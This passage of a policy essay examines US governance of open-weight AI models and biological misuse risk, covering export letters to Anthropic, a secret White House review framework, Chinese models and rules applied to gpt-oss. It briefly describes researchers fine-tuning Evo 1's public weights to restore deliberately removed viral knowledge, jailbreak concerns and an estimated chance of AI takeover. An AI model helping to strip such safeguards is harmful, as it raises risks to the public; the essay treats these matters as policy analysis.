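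The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a particular export requires a license, without first writing a general rule. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter raised the unsettled legal question of whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad types a prompt and receives an answer. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and to providing access to them. Biden's diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of some closed models, but BIS withdrew it before companies had to comply.

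Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. The Commerce Department was also worried about "diversion", the export-law term for a product reaching someone other than its approved user. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

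The clause in Trump's order that rules out licensing did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what agencies can do under that section, and export law is separate. The decision also seems to have been improvised. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the restrictions and that the law did not require them to.

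The letter worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. It could not have worked on published weights, and export rules generally exempt those. Yet the reported reason for the letter applies more strongly to open models. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but the developer of an open model cannot repair copies that other people have altered.

The administration could reasonably answer that Mythos and Fable were more dangerous because they were more capable than any open model, but that answer would not hold for long. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AISI that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap stayed about the same, open models would reach the level of Anthropic's June models between October 2026 and January 2027.

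### The August framework

On August 4, White House officials described the finished framework to AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the text. Press accounts of its contents come mainly from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it afterward, but several outlets gave similar accounts of how the framework treats open models.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the White House framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models were exempt. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national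 security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The second of those undefined terms might be broad enough to include biological weapons. But the order tells officials to base the threshold on cyber capabilities, and the framework would apply only to closed models, whatever the risk.

Axios also reports that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". The promise is odd because the government could do little about a published model anyway. The reported wording does not rule out action before release, when it would be useful, but the framework has no procedure for it because an open model does not meet the definition.

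Under the framework, companies with covered models would reportedly store the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit their own employees' access and keep logs of who used it. Officials asked to see models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Although participation was voluntary, industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky for a company whose model later caused harm.

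Open-weight developers do not face that pressure, but they may not be able to get a government review if they want one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that some companies were unsure whether they could submit an open model or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. A developer with an open model to publish and its own worst-case test results, as OpenAI had in 2025, would still have no public procedure for getting the government to check those results.

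### Whether the exemption would last

The exemption may have been provisional. Mitchell (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials at the meeting had said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of the American reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities advanced suddenly.

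That would be a sensible reason to extend the review, but it has the same timing problem as NTIA's 2024 plan. If developers do not have to show officials an open model beforehand, officials might not learn of the advance until the model is released.

No extension appears to have followed by early December 2026, though outsiders would have had trouble detecting an unannounced one because the framework stayed secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not published it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner wrote about it for Lawfare, a legal affairs website. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covered among the unresolved points.

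People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it might be more arbitrary than Biden's policies, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and a coalition of groups from the left and right also objected. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public records request for the framework's text.

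According to Mitchell, officials said the secrecy was needed for national security and because the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but not "to hide how the program works". The distinction is useful for biology, where an attacker could learn from a published test. The government could keep its biological questions secret and still announce what it would do if an open model did too well on them.

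### Why the White House may have exempted open models

The White House has not published its reasons for leaving out open models. Ramkumar described the framework as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, which fits the administration's statements since Vance's speech in Paris. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of competition from Chinese models. Sacks made a similar argument the year before when he praised gpt-oss for adding competition.

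Companies had also lobbied for open weights. Thirty-two technology companies and industry groups published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on July 24, eleven days before the White House meeting. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the following week. The timing suggests that officials heard the industry's case shortly before they presented the exemption, but it does not prove that the lobbying led to the exemption.

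In the version of the statement published by Microsoft (2026), the companies compare open weights to open-source software, which American engineers and entrepreneurs built on for generations. They argue that the country should judge its leadership in AI by how widely AI spreads through the economy, not by a single frontier model. They also admit that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

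The companies respond to those risks mainly by pointing to cybersecurity. They argue that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good, and that more people can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They add that closed models are not automatically safe and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure.

This argument is strong for cybersecurity, where a model that finds a flaw can also help a defender repair it, sometimes within hours. It is much weaker for biology. Open models can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, which usually takes far longer than a disease takes to spread. An administration that thought of misuse mainly as hacking could find the companies' argument convincing without considering biology.

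OpenAI signed the statement, although its researchers had written in 2025 that they did not expect future open models to stay below High capability in biology. The statement opposes prohibiting open weights, but Xinhua's summary of it includes no proposal for what a developer should do with a model that reaches that level.

### The Chinese models

The most common objection was that the framework omitted the models that most worried US policymakers. Fortune named the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were nearly as capable as the leading American models. The exemption Ramkumar described was for American open models, but it made little difference to the Chinese companies because the framework did not cover them anyway.

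Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on companies' cooperation. A Chinese company has little reason to give the American government its unreleased model. Hoefer described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate dispute about who could use them and what the government could buy.

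His reply is convincing about Chinese models but does not explain why the framework leaves out American ones. Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI all want good relations with the government and could submit an open model as easily as a closed one. The best argument for exempting American open models is that review would slow down only the Americans while Chinese models were released freely. That argument depends on the American model adding little to the risk. If it were better at biology than any Chinese model, a 30-day delay could prevent a real increase in danger.

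Some experts thought the exemption might help China. Chan pointed out that many of the best open models were Chinese, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework could give Chinese open-source companies an unintended "boost".

Axios also reports that the administration had considered other measures against Chinese models. One was an executive order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations subject to special export license requirements. The NSA and the national cyber director's office had considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

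These measures might reduce American companies' dependence on China or protect them from hidden security flaws. They would do little about biological misuse, because an attacker with a downloaded copy does not need an approved host and can ignore an advisory.

### Congress and the November report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on November 20. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees had studied how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used these models for tasks such as customer service and programming. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone companies had bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense.

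The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, flexible and nearly as good as the leading models, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building one. Others cover tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats and punishing the illicit extraction of capabilities from American models.

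The committees also found that Chinese models posed increasing risks as they became more capable, and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in their behavior and security. None of the five main findings mentions biological weapons, although the report's classified annex might. The Action Plan had the same gap. It called for competitive American open models without addressing what they might add to the risk of misuse.

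### Biology and support for open models

The Energy Department supported open models in 2026 through its Genesis Open Models Initiative, a program to which the government could attach a safety condition. The White House gave open models less consistent attention. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August strategy on science and technology for national security named 15 critical areas, including AI and autonomy, but never mentioned open weights or open-source software. OSTP still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

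CAISI was still the agency best placed to connect open weights with biological risk. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with Britain's AISI, was about cyberattacks, as was Trump's order.

CAISI may now find it harder to share what it learns. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models. The report comes from an investment news site and needs better confirmation. Cairncross appears to have given the instruction in June. If so, it did not stop all publication, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out later. Secrecy about biological results would be easier to justify than secrecy about what CAISI does when a model fails.

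The Action Plan relies mainly on DNA screening to counter AI-assisted pathogens, but screening does not fill this gap because it does not help open-weight developers decide whether to publish their models.

On December 2, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasizing benefits across the economy and lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA had set out its position in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). It acknowledged that malicious people could misuse both open and closed models, and asked the government to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release".

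That principle would work well for most of BSA's members. A bank that uses an open model carelessly can pay for the harm, and it makes sense to judge the bank by how it used the model, not how it obtained it. BSA does not mention biology, where the principle is much less useful. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and punishment after an outbreak would come too late for the victims. If a model could substantially help many people make such a weapon, the developer's decision to publish it would be the last chance to keep the model from them.

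## Rules that could limit open release, applied to gpt-oss

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or used several kinds of rules for when a developer may publish a model's weights. Nearly all would have allowed the release of gpt-oss, given how it scored. The rules would give different results for stronger models. One popular rule considers only the risk a release adds, so open models could become dangerous without any single release breaking the rule.

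### Leaving the choice to the developer

The White House took this position in the Action Plan. A developer knows its own model better than any official, and rules that favored closed models would help the few companies that sell them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalizing them would give other countries the lead.

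The main objection is that the developer gets the benefits of publishing a model while strangers would bear most of the harm from an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that a company pays for biological safeguards while its competitors can avoid the expense. It cites an Epoch AI review of about 370 AI models built for biology. Fewer than 3% of the publications describing those models documented any safeguards.

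Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea. It would still require their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels, as it would for closed models, and "acceptable" would have to be defined.

OpenAI chose to publish gpt-oss, so the model passes automatically. Any other model would pass too, if its developer wanted to release it.

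### Small steps toward a dangerous model

NTIA, Google and OpenAI all defended open release partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to existing dangers. This reasoning is sound for any single decision.

If officials approve each release because it adds little to the best existing open model, the small increases can add up to a dangerous one. OpenAI's own researchers warned that "a series of open-weight releases" could gradually reach High capability without any clear jump. Suppose a hypothetical test measures how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The best open model scores 50, experts consider 65 dangerous, and officials allow any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing model. Five successive releases could raise the best score to 65 while each complied with the rule.

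| Release | Score | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

The fifth release reaches the danger line but passes the rule as easily as the first. If the allowance were lowered to 1 point, reaching the line would still take only 15 releases, which several companies releasing models in turn could make fairly quickly.

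The problem would be harder to see in real tests because some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error several points wide. A tester could honestly report each 3-point gain as no significant difference. Scores also don't reflect some of what makes a model useful to an attacker, such as how easy it is to run. The larger gpt-oss model needs only one data-center chip, while R1 and Kimi K2 are several times its size. A model that is easier to run can give more people the same abilities, even if it scores no higher than its rivals.

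Officials could fix this by measuring every release against the same starting point. If they allowed scores up to 10 points above the original 50, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail. This amounts to an absolute limit, much like OpenAI's fixed baseline for High capability.

gpt-oss passes the marginal standard as NTIA wrote it. The model's lead on TroubleshootingBench would have stopped its release under a rule against any measurable advance in laboratory troubleshooting, but NTIA's standard was much looser.

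### A fixed capability threshold

OpenAI and Meta both have policies that restrict the release of models above a certain level of danger. A fixed threshold does not rise when a competitor publishes something reckless, and developers can plan for it. But nobody has agreed on where to set it, and it can remain in force after it stops being useful. If a Chinese company published a model that scored 65 in the example, the rule would still forbid an American model with the same score. An exception for models that add little to the existing danger would again allow gradual increases, now above the threshold, from 65 to 68 and then 71.

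Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt tried to estimate the harm from crossing such a threshold in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He guessed that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed behind good safeguards.

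Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he estimated had killed 30 million people. He thought open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total also depends on the increase being larger than that and on the possibility of worse pandemics. He put the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were that large.

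Greenblatt nevertheless advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and thought open models would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI's abilities. He expected open release to become harmful at higher capability levels, for example once models could greatly speed up AI research.

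His conclusion depends heavily on that 30%. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely has little to weigh against the deaths. One commenter also objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which would become dangerous later.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its threshold, partly because the tuned version was generally no better than o3. But Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, pushed to its limits, could give substantial help with weapons. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial makes that less likely. A rule that required strong evidence of safety, and so was as cautious as OpenAI had been with ChatGPT Agent, might still have blocked gpt-oss.

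### What the Belfer study recommends

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to put capability thresholds into law. Their proposal would give CAISI the power to decide which models to cover, set risk thresholds, test models, and fine developers that break the rules. Developers would have to test covered models for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results, and retest them after major updates.

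The biological tests would examine whether a model can:

- produce usable instructions for making or modifying a pathogen
- help nonexperts overcome their lack of tacit knowledge
- help make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread
- get around existing safety and security controls

Outsiders would have to be able to reproduce the results. The study also recommends mandatory reporting of safety incidents and making federal contracts, grants and computing credits conditional on meeting basic safety requirements. It recommends that Congress not override state AI laws unless the federal replacement protects people from biological risks at least as well as California's and New York's laws do.

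Sherwood-Randall and colleagues separately recommend that federal agencies set mandatory standards for publishing the weights and training code of specialized biological models, and that developers of the most advanced design tools be required to assess the risks before publishing. Their main example is Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Its developers left some viral data out of training, but other researchers fine-tuned the public weights on the missing data and made the model much better at predicting traits such as virulence.

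A general-purpose model like gpt-oss would fall under the broader testing rules, if it fell under any. The study proposes thresholds for both capability and computing power, and gpt-oss took fairly little computing power to train. Even at the chips' top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used would total about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Biden's reporting rule, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and California's SB 53 all set the cutoff at 10^26, more than six times higher. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for rules on smaller models that are unusually capable in biology.

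They acknowledge that regulation has costs and would offset some of them with tax credits, liability protection and preference in government purchasing. Their recommendations leave CAISI to decide what test result should keep a model's weights private. This is reasonable because tests change quickly, but it postpones the hardest choice.

### Waiting, filtering and managed access

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers could offer a model as a hosted service for a trial period before releasing its weights. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes opening models in stages, as evidence of their safety accumulates. A waiting period lets a developer see how people misuse a model while the developer can still respond. It helps much less if nobody uses the time to study the model or prepare defenses.

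Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before release. Greenblatt guessed that leaving problematic virology data out of training, or removing that knowledge after training, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. As with Evo 2, determined users can restore the missing knowledge, and vaccine researchers get a less helpful model.

For specialized biological models, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends giving verified users access according to each tool's risk. NTI also wants funders to offer developers cheap computing for hosting their tools this way. Managed access suits scientists who can prove who they are, but a model is no longer open if its developer chooses who gets it. An approved user who downloads the weights can also leak them.

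Gpt-oss would meet a basic filtering rule, but a stricter one might have required OpenAI to show that the filtered-out knowledge was hard to restore. A rule requiring a trial period as a hosted model would probably have delayed the release.

### Stopping attackers at the DNA supplier

Another approach is to leave the weights unrestricted and stop attackers when they try to get physical materials, whichever model they used. The White House favored this in the Action Plan, and BSA's call to tie responsibility to conduct fits it well. Greenblatt thought much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. He did not expect screening to be enough once models could help with advanced weapons research.

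The United States has not built the strong screening system that this policy requires. Domestic DNA suppliers have no general legal duty to screen orders or customers, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. The Biden administration tied federal research funding to screening in 2024, but Trump ordered a revision of that requirement in May 2025. In August 2026, the Belfer study found that the Action Plan's priorities on weapons and biosecurity had "yet to be translated into new policies".

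Suppliers that do screen orders mostly compare them with lists of known pathogens, so they can miss a sequence that is new or heavily altered. The study recommends legally requiring suppliers to screen sequences by what they do. It also recommends extending customer checks to benchtop synthesizers, which let people make DNA in their own laboratories, and applying biosafety rules to commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

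The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for screening at these points, but warns that no single measure can close every gap. The Belfer Center has elsewhere described the physical obstacles as still important but weakening.

This approach would have allowed gpt-oss to be released and would allow a far more dangerous model as well, so its value depends entirely on how well the screening works.

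### Export law after the weights are public

Some proposals would restrict models based on their country of origin. OpenAI wanted a ban on models produced in China, and Senator Hawley wanted to stop American AI from reaching China. Either might serve a strategic purpose, but where a model was made is weak evidence of its ability to help someone make a pathogen.

Export controls restrict what people may send across borders, including technology and information, usually by requiring a seller to get a license before a transfer. Cremean (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the central US statute for applying these controls to AI. Published weights generally fall outside these rules.

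Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. The main candidate chokepoints have serious limits.

| Chokepoint | What officials could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Require a license before the developer shares them with foreigners | It is unsettled whether this could lawfully stop publication |
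| Computer chips | Limit foreign developers' computing power | Running or altering an existing model takes far less |
| Hosted models | Restrict foreigners' access to a service | People with their own copies need no host |
| DNA synthesis machines | Require a license to export the most capable ones | Buyers inside the United States are unaffected |

Only the first of these rules could keep an American model's weights from becoming public, and it would probably be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. An article on Just Security argues that controls would force open-model developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging each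 model separately.

Chip controls have a mixed record. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed competitive open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning controls that fail and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. That could work for people who use gpt-oss through a commercial host, but not for those who run it privately.

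The Trump administration has kept Biden-era export controls on some DNA synthesis equipment, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. These controls miss most benchtop machines.

### "Foreign developers will publish anyway"

People who oppose limits on American open models often argue that foreign companies will publish theirs regardless. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly beyond the US government's reach. An August 2026 commentary on Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

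There is good reason not to expect too much from an American rule. The United States cannot by itself prevent the release of dangerous open models worldwide, and withholding a model accomplishes little if an equally capable one is already public, as was largely the case with gpt-oss.

Some American releases could still be harmful, even if this argument is right. The argument is a prediction about what foreign developers will do, whereas NTIA's test compares a new model with those that people can already download. Suppose an American company is ready to publish a model that scores 65 in the earlier example, while the best foreign model scores 59. Waiting would deny attackers that level of capability until another developer released a model that matched it, and governments could use the time to improve screening. Foreign competition is also no reason to skip testing, since nobody can tell whether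 a foreign model is equally dangerous without measuring both.

The argument also treats foreign decisions as fixed. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, believes the United States and China both have an interest in cooperating on biological risks from open models. An essay on Lawfare calls it a fallacy that America cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. Neither shows that China would accept a limit. But if developers in each country cite the other's latest release to justify a slightly stronger one, both can gradually reach 65.

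The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's closed models, which the government later reversed, are a small test of whether such controls can last. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard they are to sustain when similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards.

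### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin accepts that foreign developers will keep publishing models and concludes that the United States should compete by offering safer ones. He says the country has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and is a leader in safety research. In his view, it could develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and share those methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks a safety agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had advanced open models, because each would be giving up something similar.

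He suggests that the government promise to pay American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and he thinks the program would need tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies would also favor secure American open models when they buy AI. Companies with leading closed models could sell open-weight developers the right to train on those models' outputs.

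The payments would give developers a reason to meet a safety standard without banning anything, so a company could still forgo the money and publish a dangerous model. Officials would also have to decide how much biological capability would disqualify a model, a decision they have so far avoided. That decision could become more urgent if open models are trained on the outputs of the best closed models, because they might learn dangerous biology from those outputs.

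### Where the rules disagree

The table compares gpt-oss with two hypothetical American models. One is the first open model to cross an agreed danger threshold, and the other is released later and is no more capable than the first.

| Rule | gpt-oss | First model over the line | Later model, no more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Added risk must be small | Allowed | Allowed if the step is small | Allowed |
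| Fixed threshold | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Waiting period or filtering | Allowed, perhaps later | Allowed after the wait or adequate filtering | Allowed after the wait or adequate filtering |
| DNA screening only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on Chinese models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on AI exports to China | Probably refused | Probably refused | Probably refused |

The one rule likely to have blocked the release of gpt-oss would have done so for reasons unrelated to biology. Otherwise, the model would have failed only under unusually strict versions of the rules, such as a ban on any advance in laboratory troubleshooting or a demand for strong proof that it was below the threshold. Officials could therefore welcome gpt-oss without choosing among the rules.

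The same is probably true of Gemma 3 and Llama 4, although there are no published biological scores for either model. No American developer is known to have released an open model in 2025 that it had found to cross its own biological threshold. The government never had to decide whether to object to such a release. It could have set a limit in advance, as OpenAI and Meta had done for themselves.
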